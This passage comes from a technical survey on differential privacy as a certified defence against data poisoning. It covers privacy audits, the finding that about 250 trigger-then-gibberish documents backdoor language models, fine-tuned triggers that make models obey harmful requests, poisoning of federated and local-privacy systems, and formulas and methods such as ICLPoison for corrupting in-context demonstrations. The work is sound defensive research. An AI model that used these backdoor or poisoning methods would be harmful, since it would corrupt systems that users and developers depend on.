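Suppose 400 of 500 models trained with one poisoned record pass the test, compared with 100 of 500 trained on clean data. Then ε is at least about 1.1, at 99% confidence. If the same effect took eight poisoned records, the bound would be only 0.14. The bound also depends on the number of models. With 500 of each kind, it cannot exceed 4.54, even if every model trained with the one poisoned record passes and no clean model does.

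Ordinary backdoor attacks are a poor way to audit differential privacy. Jagielski and colleagues put a white square in the corner of images from a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST and trained with gradient clipping but no noise. The true ε is infinite without noise, but the attack gave a lower bound of only 0.11. Such attacks depend on large gradients, which clipping shrinks.

Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed a poisoned example for clipped training. It points in the direction in which the ordinary data vary least, where a small push is easier to distinguish from normal variation. Without noise and with fixed starting weights, a single such record produced the maximum measurable value of 4.54. Clipping alone had stopped most one-record attacks in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, but this result confirms the concern that an attacker who knows about the clipping can design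 a record whose influence survives it.

With noise, the measured values were well below the proven ones. The table gives the best result over three clipping thresholds for a small neural network.

| Proven ε | Measured, fixed starting weights | Measured, usual random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |

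These values limit how much better privacy accounting could increase the certified radius. At a proven ε of 1, a 99% vote between two classes has a certified radius of 3. If the true ε is at least 0.15, no certificate that depends only on ε could raise that radius above 26.

Random starting weights made the poison harder to detect. Every model in the table had a training accuracy of 96% to 98%, so a defender can randomise the weights with little loss of accuracy. Existing proofs don't give a stronger guarantee when the weights are random, because they hold for any starting weights, including ones an attacker has chosen.

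### Audits that come close to the proven ε

Later audits narrowed the gap, mainly by giving the auditor more power. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) let the auditor see every update during training and insert a chosen gradient. The measured ε then nearly matched the proven one, even with an otherwise natural dataset. The audit needed only two training runs because each update provides an observation.

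Much of this efficiency comes from using the shape of Gaussian noise instead of a single pair (ε, δ), a change that also enlarges certificates. In one comparison, Nasr and colleagues needed 100 million observations to get a tight result with the pair and 1,000 with the Gaussian formula. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) planted many test records in one training run, observed the updates, and recovered 63% to 84% of the proven ε.

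A poisoner usually has less power than these auditors. The poisoner inserts records before training and wants the final model to give a certain answer, so audits that use only training records and the final model are more relevant. The table lists several such audits of models trained with a proven ε of 10.

| Planted record and starting weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image, ordinary start | 2.45 | 0.47 |
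| Jagielski and colleagues' poison, ordinary start | 3.46 | 2.93 |
| Crafted record, ordinary start | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| Crafted record, worst-case start | 6.48 | 4.96 |
| Crafted record, worst-case start, 1,000 training records | 7.21 | 6.95 |

The first two rows come from *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), and the others from *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024). The training settings differ, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little.

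To get worst-case starting weights, Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained the model without privacy on similar data. The model then already predicts ordinary records well, so their gradients are small and the planted record stands out. Something similar happens when a developer takes a publicly pretrained model and privately trains only its last layer. There, one record on CIFAR-10 gave a measured ε of 7.69 even with ordinary starting weights, and 8.30 with worst-case ones. The proven ε therefore doesn't overstate the privacy loss by much in this common use of private training.

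The mislabelled image in the first row is closest to a simple poisoning attack, in which someone inserts a picture with the wrong label so that the model learns that label. On CIFAR-10, its measured influence was less than a twentieth of what ε = 10 permits. If influence grows with the number of copies as group privacy allows, overturning a 99% vote would take nine copies of a record with an influence of 0.47, whereas the guarantee at ε = 10 permits a single record to do it. The certificate thus seems to greatly overestimate the effect of this attack, but other records in the table had much more influence.

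Auditors can also optimise the planted records. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) did this and obtained lower bounds on ε several times higher than earlier ones, though the gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides more of the signal. A low audit result is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the auditor may have used a poor record.

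Most audits also plant one record, or many that they analyse separately. Certificates depend on the bound for k cooperating records, which these audits test less directly than ε. A learner's privacy loss could reach the proven ε for one record even if a hundred poisoned records together had much less effect than group privacy allows.

### Filters and faulty software

Modi and colleagues show that a defence can reduce the measured influence without changing the proven ε. Their version of DP-SGD periodically scores each record, for example by the largest entry of its gradient, and stops using the highest-scoring records in each class. The score depends only on the record and the privately trained model, and they prove that two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering.

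For Jagielski and colleagues' poison, the filter reduced the measured ε to zero, from 3.46 on MNIST and 2.93 on CIFAR-10. It discarded 8% to 10% of the training data and lowered test accuracy by less than a percentage point. When the poison was a mislabelled MNIST image, the measured ε was still 0.69 after filtering. The filter is a promising practical defence, but it doesn't change the certified radius, and a new kind of poison might get through it.

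An audit can also produce a value above the proven ε, which means the proof does not apply to the software. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found this in four implementations, three of them based on Opacus, a widely used library from Meta. They trace the problem to dividing by the batch size, a step the usual analysis leaves out.

If the software calculates the expected batch size from the number of records, adding a record makes the divisor slightly larger and the noise in every weight slightly smaller. The change is tiny in one weight but can become detectable across many. The audits used small datasets because tight auditing at realistic sizes takes too much computation. A certificate calculated from the reported ε could overstate the robustness of a predictor trained with such software. Dividing by a constant chosen without using the dataset would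 avoid the problem, because it only post-processes a sum that is already private.

### Language models and 250 poisoned documents

The certified radii in earlier sections range from a few records to several hundred. Comparing them with the attacks in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) can help show whether radii of this size would matter for a language model. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor in the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

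The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors they had inserted during pretraining, so a backdoor might not survive later training.

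These training runs did not use differential privacy. Suppose they had, with δ = 0 and a single document as the record, and let β be the probability that training on clean data produces a model with this behaviour. Then 250 poisoned documents could raise that probability to at most e^{250ε}β. The table gives the largest β for which this bound stays below one half.

| ε | β must be below |
|---|---|
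| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |

Nothing in clean training text would lead a model to produce gibberish after an arbitrary phrase, so β is probably tiny. But nobody could train enough models to show that it is below 10⁻¹². A positive δ weakens the guarantee further. At δ = 0.00001, the group-privacy slack for 250 changes is already above 1 at ε = 0.05, so only the first row would still give a guarantee.

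The Gaussian formula gives a somewhat better result. For β = 0.01, it covers 250 documents if one document shifts the output by less than 0.0093 standard deviations of the noise (ε ≈ 0.025 at δ = 0.00001). At ε = 1, the shift is about 0.25 and it covers only nine documents. If the software splits documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens, into shorter sequences, a guarantee for single training sequences would have to cover more than 250 changes.

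The comparison is encouraging in one respect, because the attack needed a nearly constant number of documents, whereas the certified radius of DP-SGD grows with the dataset. The radius reached about 4,600 in the earlier extrapolation to 400 million records, but that figure assumed batches of 128. State-of-the-art private training uses large batches to limit the damage from noise, and by the same formula a batch of 1.28 million would reduce the radius to 46. Experiments would have to show whether a language model could remain useful with enough noise to certify a radius of 250 documents.

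### When users add the noise themselves

In the settings so far, a trusted party holds the true records and adds the noise. Under local differential privacy, each user randomises their answer before sending it, so the collector never sees the true answers. Google, Microsoft and Apple have used such systems to collect usage statistics. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) showed that stronger privacy makes these systems easier to manipulate.

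Consider a yes-or-no question and randomised response, the simplest local method. Each user reports their true answer with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer with probability q = 1 − p. At ε = 0.1, p is 0.525 and q is 0.475, so the reports are close to coin flips. The collector corrects for the randomisation with

estimated share of "yes" = (reported share of "yes" − q)/(p − q).

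The correction divides by 0.05, so it multiplies any change in the reported share by 20. This is appropriate for honest users, whose answers the randomisation has weakened, but a fake user can skip the randomisation and always report "yes".

Suppose 9,900 honest users would all truthfully answer "no" and 100 fake users report "yes". About 4,703 honest reports will be "yes" by chance, which gives 4,803 in total, or 48.03%. The corrected estimate is (0.4803 − 0.4750)/0.04996, or about 10.5%. The fake users are 1% of the total but shift the estimate by 10.5 percentage points. In general, when the true share is near zero, a fraction f of fake users shifts the estimate by

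f · e^ε/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, 1% of fake users shift the estimate by 1.6 points. Without any privacy, they would shift it by 1 point.

At ε = 0.1, the attack shifts the estimate by 10.5 points regardless of the survey's size, as long as the share of fake users stays the same. With 10,000 users, the privacy noise gives the estimate a standard error of about 10 points, so the attack is hard to distinguish from chance. With a million users, the standard error falls to 1 point, well below the shift.

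Cao and colleagues found similar effects when users choose among many items. When 5% of users were fake, an attacker could place ten arbitrary items among the 15 the system identified as most popular, in all three datasets. Detecting fake users from patterns in their reports worked almost perfectly for one protocol, but for another the attack still raised the combined estimated frequency of ten items by 0.43 after the collector applied both detection and a correction that makes the frequencies add up to 1.

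None of this contradicts the certificate for central privacy. That certificate assumes every record, honest or corrupt, passes through the private algorithm, which limits the record's influence and adds noise the attacker does not control. In local privacy, the attacker controls the randomisation of the fake reports and can leave it out. Local privacy still protects honest users' answers from the collector, but it does not limit how much a dishonest user can change the estimate.

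### Backdoors in private federated learning

Federated learning has the same weakness when participants run DP-SGD on their own computers. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in this setting and six defences that try to detect and remove suspicious updates.

The first experiment compared two simple strategies on MNIST with ε = 1, where 20% of the participants in each round were malicious. Malicious participants who followed the privacy procedure planted a weaker backdoor than those who skipped it, as one would expect from clipping and noise. But the noise also made their updates look more like everyone else's, so the defences had trouble detecting them. Updates from those who skipped the procedure were easier to detect.

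Li and colleagues designed a coordinated attack that avoids this trade-off. Across three image datasets and one text dataset, the backdoor worked an average of 90.3% of the time against the six defences under a moderate privacy budget. The countermeasures they tried either substantially lowered the model's accuracy or weakened its privacy. Privacy noise can therefore undermine a defence that relies on spotting unusual updates, even if the same noise weakens a simple attack.

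The coordinated attack violates the assumption that everyone clips and adds noise as instructed. Attackers who follow the procedure satisfy that assumption, but they poison far more data than any certificate discussed so far covers. Each malicious participant poisoned half of its data, so if all participants held equal shares of MNIST, about 6,000 training images were poisoned.

Xie and colleagues' user-level certificate requires only an honest server and holds even when malicious participants coordinate. But in the earlier example it covered only three malicious users, while Li and colleagues' MNIST test had six among the 30 participants in each round.

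## Does private pretraining protect an in-context learner from corrupted training prompts?

An in-context learner uses the same weights for every task, so an attacker who corrupts its pretraining prompts can affect its answers to prompts written later. Bonnerjee and colleagues pretrain such a learner with differential privacy and prove a theorem about its robustness. The theorem is too weak to establish any robustness, but the privacy guarantee yields a robustness certificate without the theorem.

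The theorem, proof and experiment discussed here are from the April 2025 version of Bonnerjee and colleagues' paper. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 may state or prove the theorem differently.

### What the pretrained weights do

The linear-attention model from the first section predicts ŷ = ⟨Γ, Z⟩, where only Γ comes from pretraining. Z is computed from the prompt, which contains L demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query q, with each input a list of D numbers. Up to a fixed scaling, Z is q hᵀ, where h is the average of yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction is the average of yᵢ · (qᵀΓxᵢ). Each label is therefore weighted by the similarity between its input and the query, as measured by Γ.

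Suppose D = 2 and the task is y = 3a + b for an input (a, b). The demonstrations have inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their labels are 4 and 2. Then h is (3, 1), which matches the coefficients of the task. If Γ is the identity matrix, the prediction for the query (1, 2) is 3 + 2 = 5, which is correct. If all inputs were twice as large, h would be (12, 4), and the model would need a Γ one quarter the size.

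The model thus learns during pretraining how inputs usually vary. An attacker who doubles Γ doubles every later prediction on every task, even if all the demonstrations given at inference time are uncorrupted.

Fitting Γ is an ordinary regression problem. Each pretraining prompt provides a matrix Z and the correct answer for its query, and the goal is to make ⟨Γ, Z⟩ close to that answer. Without a privacy requirement, one could use ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights.

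### How NoisyHead trains them

Bonnerjee and colleagues call their private algorithm NoisyHead. Like DP-SGD, it clips each record's contribution to the gradient and adds Gaussian noise, but every step averages over all N pretraining prompts. Each step also projects Γ onto a ball of radius R. If the square root of the sum of Γ's squared entries exceeds R, the algorithm scales Γ down until that root equals R. The projection doesn't use the training data, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. After T steps, the algorithm releases the final Γ.

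Because the record is a whole pretraining prompt, an attacker who rewrites every demonstration in one prompt has changed only one record. NoisyHead adds enough noise for each of its T steps to satisfy (ε/T, δ/T), and these guarantees add up to (ε, δ) overall. This method is simple and valid, but it requires much more noise than modern accounting when T is large.

### What the noise costs

More steps bring Γ closer to the best fit, but they also split the privacy budget into smaller parts, so each step needs more noise. Bonnerjee and colleagues analyse this tradeoff for in-context linear regression.

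Let s be the largest contribution that clipping allows. Replacing one prompt can then move the average by up to 2s/N. Γ has about D² entries. With a learning rate of 1 and the standard formula for Gaussian noise, the expected squared length of the noise added in one step is

8 · D² s² T² · ln(1.25T/δ) / (N² ε²).

With N = 5,000, D = 5, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and s = 1, the noise has a length of about 0.15 after T = 10 steps and about 1.7 after T = 100. The identity matrix, which would be a good Γ for inputs of unit variance, has a length of only 2.2, so the result after 100 steps would be very noisy. If each step halves the remaining optimisation error, the best time to stop is after about six steps.

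The error due to privacy also depends on whether the prompts outnumber the weights. When N is much larger than D², the training error rises in every direction away from the best fit, so later steps shrink the noise from earlier ones. The number of steps needs to grow only like log N. Ignoring logarithms, the squared error due to privacy then falls like 1/N², while the squared error from limited data falls like 1/N, so with enough prompts privacy adds little to the total.

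When there are fewer prompts than weights, some directions in weight space have no effect on the training error. At D = 100, for example, Γ has about 10,000 entries, so 5,000 prompts leave at least half of the directions undetermined. The data doesn't pull the weights back in those directions, so the noise accumulates, and its squared length grows roughly like T³ instead of T². Predictions on new prompts usually depend on some of these directions, so the noise affects them. A ridge penalty limits the accumulation by pulling all weights towards zero, and the projection stops it at radius R.

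These calculations hold s fixed. In practice, s may have to grow with D, because Z is larger for longer inputs and a low threshold would then clip most ordinary prompts.

### The robustness theorem

The robustness theorem compares two runs of NoisyHead. One uses clean prompts, and the other uses the same prompts after an attacker has corrupted one of them by at most a stated amount. The theorem bounds the difference between the two models' predictions on a new prompt.

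The following criticism is an independent analysis of the proof and does not come from Bonnerjee and colleagues. In essence, the proof uses the fact that both runs end inside the ball of radius R. If Γ and Γ′ are the two final matrices, then

|⟨Γ, Z⟩ − ⟨Γ′, Z⟩| ≤ ‖Γ − Γ′‖ · ‖Z‖ ≤ 2R‖Z‖.

This is true of any two matrices in the ball, however the learner arrived at them. For example, if R = 2 and ‖Z‖ = 3, the projection alone keeps every prediction between −6 and 6, so two predictions can differ by at most 12, which is the value of the bound.

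The bound contains no ε, so stronger privacy does not improve it, and it would be the same for a learner that added no noise. It would also hold if the two runs had used unrelated datasets. The bound does not measure robustness to corruption, because it is the same whether the attacker corrupts one prompt or all 5,000.

If the bound 2R‖Z‖ on the difference between the two models' predictions shrinks to zero, the predictions themselves shrink to zero too. This is because the zero matrix is also in the ball, so comparing Γ with it gives |⟨Γ, Z⟩| ≤ R‖Z‖. In this limit the two models agree because both predict zero, so the bound is not useful for a regression task whose correct answers are not zero.

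Another step in the appendix bounds the size of Σ yᵢxᵢ using the size of Σ xᵢ, as if the labels were unrelated to the inputs. This is a problem because the labels in this task are computed from the inputs. For example, with y = 2x and inputs 1 and −1, the inputs sum to 0, but the products yᵢxᵢ sum to 4.

The difference is large in realistic prompts. With L = 500, D = 5 and independent inputs of mean zero and unit variance, the average input has a length of about 0.1. The average of yᵢxᵢ is close to the vector of the task's coefficients, whose length would be about 2.2 if each coefficient is around 1. Longer prompts make the average input smaller but leave the average of yᵢxᵢ at about the same size. A correct bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

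‖average of yᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ √(average of yᵢ²) · √(largest variance of the inputs in any direction),

where the variance is measured around zero. This bound is about the right size in the example, and it does not shrink as L grows. A privacy proof could not rely on the typical size of a prompt in any case, since it has to cover arbitrary prompts. It has to use limits that clipping actually enforces.

### A bound that uses clipping

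A more informative theorem is possible for this learner because its training problem is convex. As explained earlier, clipping alone gives no certificate for a neural network, since a small early change to the parameters can grow during training. With linear attention, such a change shrinks if the clean prompts determine Γ well.

Suppose k prompts differ between the two runs, and give both runs the same random noise. In each step, the corrupted prompts can push the two weight matrices apart by at most 2ks/N times the learning rate. Suppose also that the training error on the clean prompts, after clipping, has a curvature of at least m everywhere in the ball. For a sufficiently small learning rate, each step then also reduces the existing distance between the matrices by a fraction equal to m times the learning rate. The projection cannot increase this distance. The two effects balance when

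‖Γ − Γ′‖ = 2ks/(mN),

so the distance never exceeds that value, and the predictions differ by at most 2ks‖Z‖/(mN).

With s = 1, m = 1 and N = 5,000, one corrupted prompt moves Γ by at most 0.0004. The published argument allows Γ to move by 2R, which is 10,000 times as large if R = 2. Corrupting 1% of the prompts moves Γ by at most 0.02.

This bound does not depend on the noise, which cancels when both runs use the same random numbers. A defender who cares only about poisoning could therefore clip without adding noise and get a deterministic guarantee, provided the curvature condition holds. That condition fails when there are fewer prompts than weights, unless the training objective includes a ridge penalty.

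### One corrupted prompt among 5,000

Bonnerjee and colleagues also tested robustness in a simulation with N = 5,000 prompts of L = 500 demonstrations each, D = 5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. When they corrupted one prompt, NoisyHead was robust but ridge regression was not.

The corruption was a shift of size cNᵖ, a constant times a power of the number of prompts. This is far larger than the theorem permits, so the theorem does not cover this experiment. The paper's introduction describes robustness when an attacker corrupts a fraction of the prompts, but the theorem and the experiment both involve only one corrupted prompt, which is 0.02% of a set of 5,000.

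Ridge regression was an easy opponent because it does not clip. Consider a one-dimensional version in which every clean prompt has Z = 1 and the answer 1, so the correct Γ is 1. The attacker replaces one of the 5,000 prompts with one that has Z = 100 and the answer −100. Without a penalty, the best fit becomes

Γ = (4,999 − 10,000)/(4,999 + 10,000) ≈ −0.33.

Without clipping, one corrupted prompt reversed the sign of every later prediction. If training instead clips each prompt's contribution to the gradient at 1 and adds no noise, the corrupted prompt can contribute at most 1 against 4,999 clean prompts, so training settles at Γ = 1 − 1/4,999, or about 0.9998.

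In this example, clipping removes almost all of the damage. The same might be true in the simulation, but comparing NoisyHead with unclipped ridge regression cannot show this, because the two methods differ in clipping, projection and noise. A third learner with the same clipping and projection but no noise would show what the noise contributes. If it did as well as NoisyHead, the experiment would be evidence that bounded influence protects against corrupted prompts, but not that privacy does.

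### What the privacy guarantee certifies

Group privacy gives a certificate for corrupted pretraining prompts that does depend on ε. Choose any outcome that depends on the final weights and has a probability of at least 0.95 when the prompts are clean. For example, the outcome could be that the model's answer to a given prompt is within 0.5 of the correct value. With δ = 0, k corrupted prompts can raise the probability of failure from 0.05 to at most 0.05e^{kε}. This stays below one half if

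k < ln(10)/ε,

which is 4.6 at ε = 0.5. The certificate therefore covers up to four prompts. It still covers four with the simulation's δ of 0.01, though only narrowly:

| Corrupted prompts | Largest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 16.2% |
| 3 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 46.8% |
| 5 | 78.1% |

The simulation covers only the first changed prompt, which can raise the failure rate by at most about four percentage points. This bound holds for a shift of any size, whereas the published theorem limits the shift.

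The earlier certificates for classifiers protected the label that most training runs produce. A certificate for regression can protect the median prediction in the same way. If 95% of models trained on clean prompts give an answer between 4.5 and 5.5, more than half still do after four corruptions, so the median stays in that interval. A defender would need at least 135 training runs, all with answers in the interval, to establish the 95% figure with 99.9% confidence. That is feasible for a model with 25 weights but would take a great deal of compute for a large language model.

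An outcome can also cover many tasks, because they all use the same Γ. If the model's average error over a collection of future tasks is below some level in 95% of clean runs, the table applies to that outcome too, but this does not protect each task separately.

The slack from δ = 0.01 limits the certificate to seven corrupted prompts, even if the outcome is certain on clean data.

NoisyHead's own noise can support a much larger radius. The calculation with a single pair (ε, δ) ignores how much noise the algorithm wastes by dividing the budget evenly among its steps. If every prompt takes part in every step, the whole run is at least as private as one Gaussian release in which each prompt shifts the output by

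μ = ε / √(2T · ln(1.25T/δ))

standard deviations. The Gaussian formula from the section on certified radii then covers k < Φ⁻¹(p)/μ corrupted prompts. The table gives the result for p = 0.95, again with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. It expresses the noise in each step as a multiple of the largest change that replacing one prompt can cause.

| Steps | Noise per step | Corrupted prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
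| 1 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 76 | 39 |
| 100 | 869 | 142 |

At 100 steps, the algorithm could use about 28 times less noise and still satisfy ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The certificate would then cover five prompts. The radius of 142 therefore comes from excess noise, and it applies only if 95% of the models still succeed despite that noise. With 100 steps and the earlier settings, the norm of the noise was almost as large as that of a good Γ, so fewer than 95% might succeed.

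The choice of record also matters when the attacker spreads the corruption out. Four corrupted prompts may contain 2,000 bad demonstrations out of the simulation's 2.5 million, and the certificate for ε = 0.5 covers all of them. But five bad demonstrations in five different prompts count as five changed records, which is more than the certificate covers. The actual damage from those five would probably be small, since each is only one of 500 demonstrations in its prompt. We could prove this if the learner also clipped every demonstration, because one demonstration could then move h by only a small amount.

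None of these calculations requires linear attention. If someone trained the transformer of Garg and colleagues with DP-SGD, treating each whole pretraining prompt as one record, the group-privacy certificate would hold for the same ε and δ. The curvature-based bound would not carry over, because training a transformer is not a convex problem.

The certificate does not cover corrupted demonstrations in the prompt when the model is used. Anwar and colleagues found that these can force both linear transformers and models with the GPT-2 architecture to give an answer the attacker chose.

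## How far can one corrupted demonstration move an in-context prediction?

Even perfectly private weights do not limit how far one demonstration can move a prediction. Suppose a developer ignores the pretraining data and sets Γ, the weight matrix of the linear-attention model, to the identity. The weights are then perfectly private (ε = δ = 0), and the model can still learn linear tasks in context if its inputs have unit variance. But an attacker who controls one demonstration can make the model predict any value, so any limit has to come from how the model processes its prompt.

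### Linear attention

With L demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query q, the linear-attention model predicts

ŷ = (1/L) · Σ yᵢ · (qᵀΓxᵢ).

Suppose an attacker wants the answer t and may replace one demonstration with (x\*, y\*). Setting ŷ = t and solving for the label gives

y\* = (L·t − S) / (qᵀΓx\*),

where S is the sum of yᵢ · (qᵀΓxᵢ) over the other demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues derive this attack and prove that it works at every stage of pretraining, except for inputs that have zero probability of occurring. The input x\* can be an ordinary one, so that only the label looks odd. The attacker can also keep an ordinary label and put the corruption in the features.

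In the earlier one-dimensional example, four demonstrations follow the rule y = 2x, and Γ and the query are both 1. The three honest demonstrations contribute 2 each, so an attacker can move the prediction to −100 by giving the input 1 the label −406. With 400 demonstrations, the label would have to be −40,798. A longer prompt makes the corruption easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

Clipping does. Scale the query and every input to length 1, and clip every label to the range from −C to C. Let ‖Γ‖ be the largest factor by which Γ can stretch a vector. Each term in the sum is then at most C‖Γ‖ in size, so replacing one demonstration moves the prediction by at most

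2C‖Γ‖/L,

and replacing k demonstrations moves it by at most k times as much. This is a worst-case guarantee for every prompt, and it needs neither noise nor a vote. NoisyHead's projection keeps ‖Γ‖ below R, which would make the limit 2CR/L, but the privacy noise contributes nothing to it.

The limit is less useful when there are more input variables, D. If unit-length inputs point evenly in all directions, the average of yᵢxᵢ is 1/D of the task's coefficient vector, so an accurate model needs a Γ of about D times the identity. With D = 20 and L = 1,000, one demonstration can then move the prediction by at most 0.04C. With 40 demonstrations, the best multiple of the identity is about 13.6, and the limit rises to 0.68C. If C is just large enough never to clip an uncorrupted label, a typical label has a size of about 0.22C. One corrupted demonstration among 40 could therefore move the prediction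 by up to about three times the size of a typical label.

The limit also gives a certified radius for a classifier that uses only the sign of ŷ. Replacing k demonstrations cannot change the sign if k < |ŷ|L/(2C‖Γ‖). With L = 1,000, ‖Γ‖ = 20 and a typical prediction of 0.22C, the certified radius is five demonstrations.

### Softmax attention

Most transformers use softmax attention, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Consider a single layer that outputs a weighted average of the labels:

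ŷ = Σ aᵢyᵢ, where aᵢ = e^{sᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{sⱼ}

and sᵢ is the score that measures how well demonstration i matches the query. An unbounded label can still move this average anywhere, because every weight is positive. If the labels are clipped to C, the prediction always stays between −C and C, but one demonstration might take nearly all the weight and determine the answer alone.

Suppose the scores lie between −B and B. A demonstration gets the most weight when its own score is B and all the others are −B, so its weight is at most

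w = e^{2B} / (e^{2B} + L − 1).

Replacing one demonstration leaves the other scores unchanged, so the average over the remaining demonstrations also stays the same. The prediction therefore moves by at most 2Cw. The table gives both limits for 100 demonstrations.

| Score limit B | Largest weight of one demonstration | Largest change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.14C |
| 2 | 36% | 0.71C |
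| 3 | 80% | 1.61C |
| 5 | 99.55% | 1.99C |

At B = 5, keeping the largest weight down to 7% would take about 290,000 demonstrations.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the spread between the highest and lowest attention scores, which corresponds to 2B, in two of Google's Gemma models. While the models read a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread per head was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. A spread of 5.7 would allow one item out of 100 to take up to 75% of the weight, and one out of 4,000 up to 7%. But the widest spread in any head was 32.7, which would allow one item to take almost all the weight in either case. These measurements also come from ordinary text, and an attacker could look for text that produces a wider spread.

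A developer can cap the spread by limiting the size of the query and key matrices and of the vectors they multiply. But a head needs a wide spread to pick out the most relevant demonstration from a long prompt, and Veličković and colleagues prove that it can do this only if its weights are large enough. Such a head can also pick out a demonstration that an attacker has designed to match the query.

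Small perturbations are easier to control. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) states that a change of η in one score moves the softmax weights by at most e^{2B}η/L in total. For B = 1, L = 100 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.7% of the total weight.

### Attacks on trained transformers

A full transformer has many layers, so neither formula applies to it directly. Anwar and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on linear regression with 20 variables and 40 demonstrations, then attacked them. They chose some demonstrations at random and adjusted them by gradient descent until the model's answer approached a target, the answer an unrelated linear function would give.

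Changing the features of one demonstration brought an eight-layer model's answer very close to the target. Attacks that changed only labels generally had to alter several demonstrations, whereas changing one label is enough against linear attention. Standard transformers normalise the size of their internal vectors, which may reduce the effect of an extreme label.

Longer prompts helped when the number of corrupted demonstrations was fixed, but not when their share of the prompt was fixed. This fits the linear-attention bound, in which the influence of k corrupted demonstrations in a prompt of length L is proportional to k/L.

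More layers did not consistently help against an attacker who can alter demonstrations freely, but they may help against a weaker attacker who can only add correct but misleading examples. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that deeper models were harder to mislead with such examples. In one test, GPT-2 models had to name Rafael Nadal's best sport after reading repeated statements that he is not good at basketball. The 12-layer model switched from "tennis" to "basketball" after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight, and the 36-layer model after eleven. These models also differ in width, so the test does not isolate depth, but the paper's theoretical analysis does. It treats each layer as one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations, and finds that a model taking many small steps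 is less easily misled than one taking a few large ones.

An attacker who cannot see the model's weights has to design the corruption on another model. Anwar and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers, but poorly between larger ones, even when the larger models differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks calculated from the linear-attention formula made the GPT-2 models' answers much less accurate without bringing them close to the target. So hiding a large model's weights makes it harder to force a particular answer, but offers less protection against an attacker who only wants a wrong answer.

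### Poisoned demonstrations for language models

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with an attack called ICLPoison. The attack leaves the labels correct and makes at most five small edits to the text of each demonstration. The edits may replace words with near-synonyms, replace single characters, or add tokens at the end. The attack searches for the edits that most distort the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it produces its answer. The attacker doesn't need to know the test questions.

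The main experiments poisoned the entire pool of examples, so all five demonstrations in each prompt were corrupted. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean data and under the most damaging type of edit. The poison for GPT-4 was designed on Llama2-7B.

| Task | Llama2-7B, clean | Llama2-7B, poisoned | GPT-4, clean | GPT-4, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 88.6 | 18.5 | 95.1 | 81.5 |
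| Grammatical acceptability, 2 classes | 63.8 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 69.6 |
| Emotions in tweets, 4 classes | 73.1 | 11.9 | 84.9 | 78.1 |
| Sentiment of poems, 3 classes | 62.9 | 17.2 | 72.4 | 56.7 |
| News topics, 4 classes | 73.2 | 11.9 | 90.4 | 83.1 |

Three other open models of 6 to 7 billion parameters did about as badly as Llama2-7B, and GPT-3.5 lost 12 to 20 percentage points. The lowest accuracies are well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so a model with 18.5% accuracy must either be choosing the wrong class systematically or often failing to name a valid class. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, but a user would notice invalid answers much more easily.

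He and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of one corrupted demonstration when they poisoned only 10% of the film reviews. Llama2-7B's accuracy fell by a little over 7 points. With five demonstrations drawn at random, about 41% of prompts contain at least one poisoned review, and most of those contain exactly one. If the other prompts are unaffected, accuracy on the affected ones falls by about 17 points. One poisoned demonstration out of five therefore did substantial damage, but far less than the 70 points lost when all five were poisoned.

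Clipping labels would not stop this attack, because the attack edits the text and leaves the labels correct. Replacing the labels with random ones did less harm than editing the text. Random labels lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by 6.5 points on film reviews, though by almost 30 on emotions in tweets. Having GPT-4 paraphrase the poisoned reviews raised accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% when the attack had added tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% when it had substituted synonyms.

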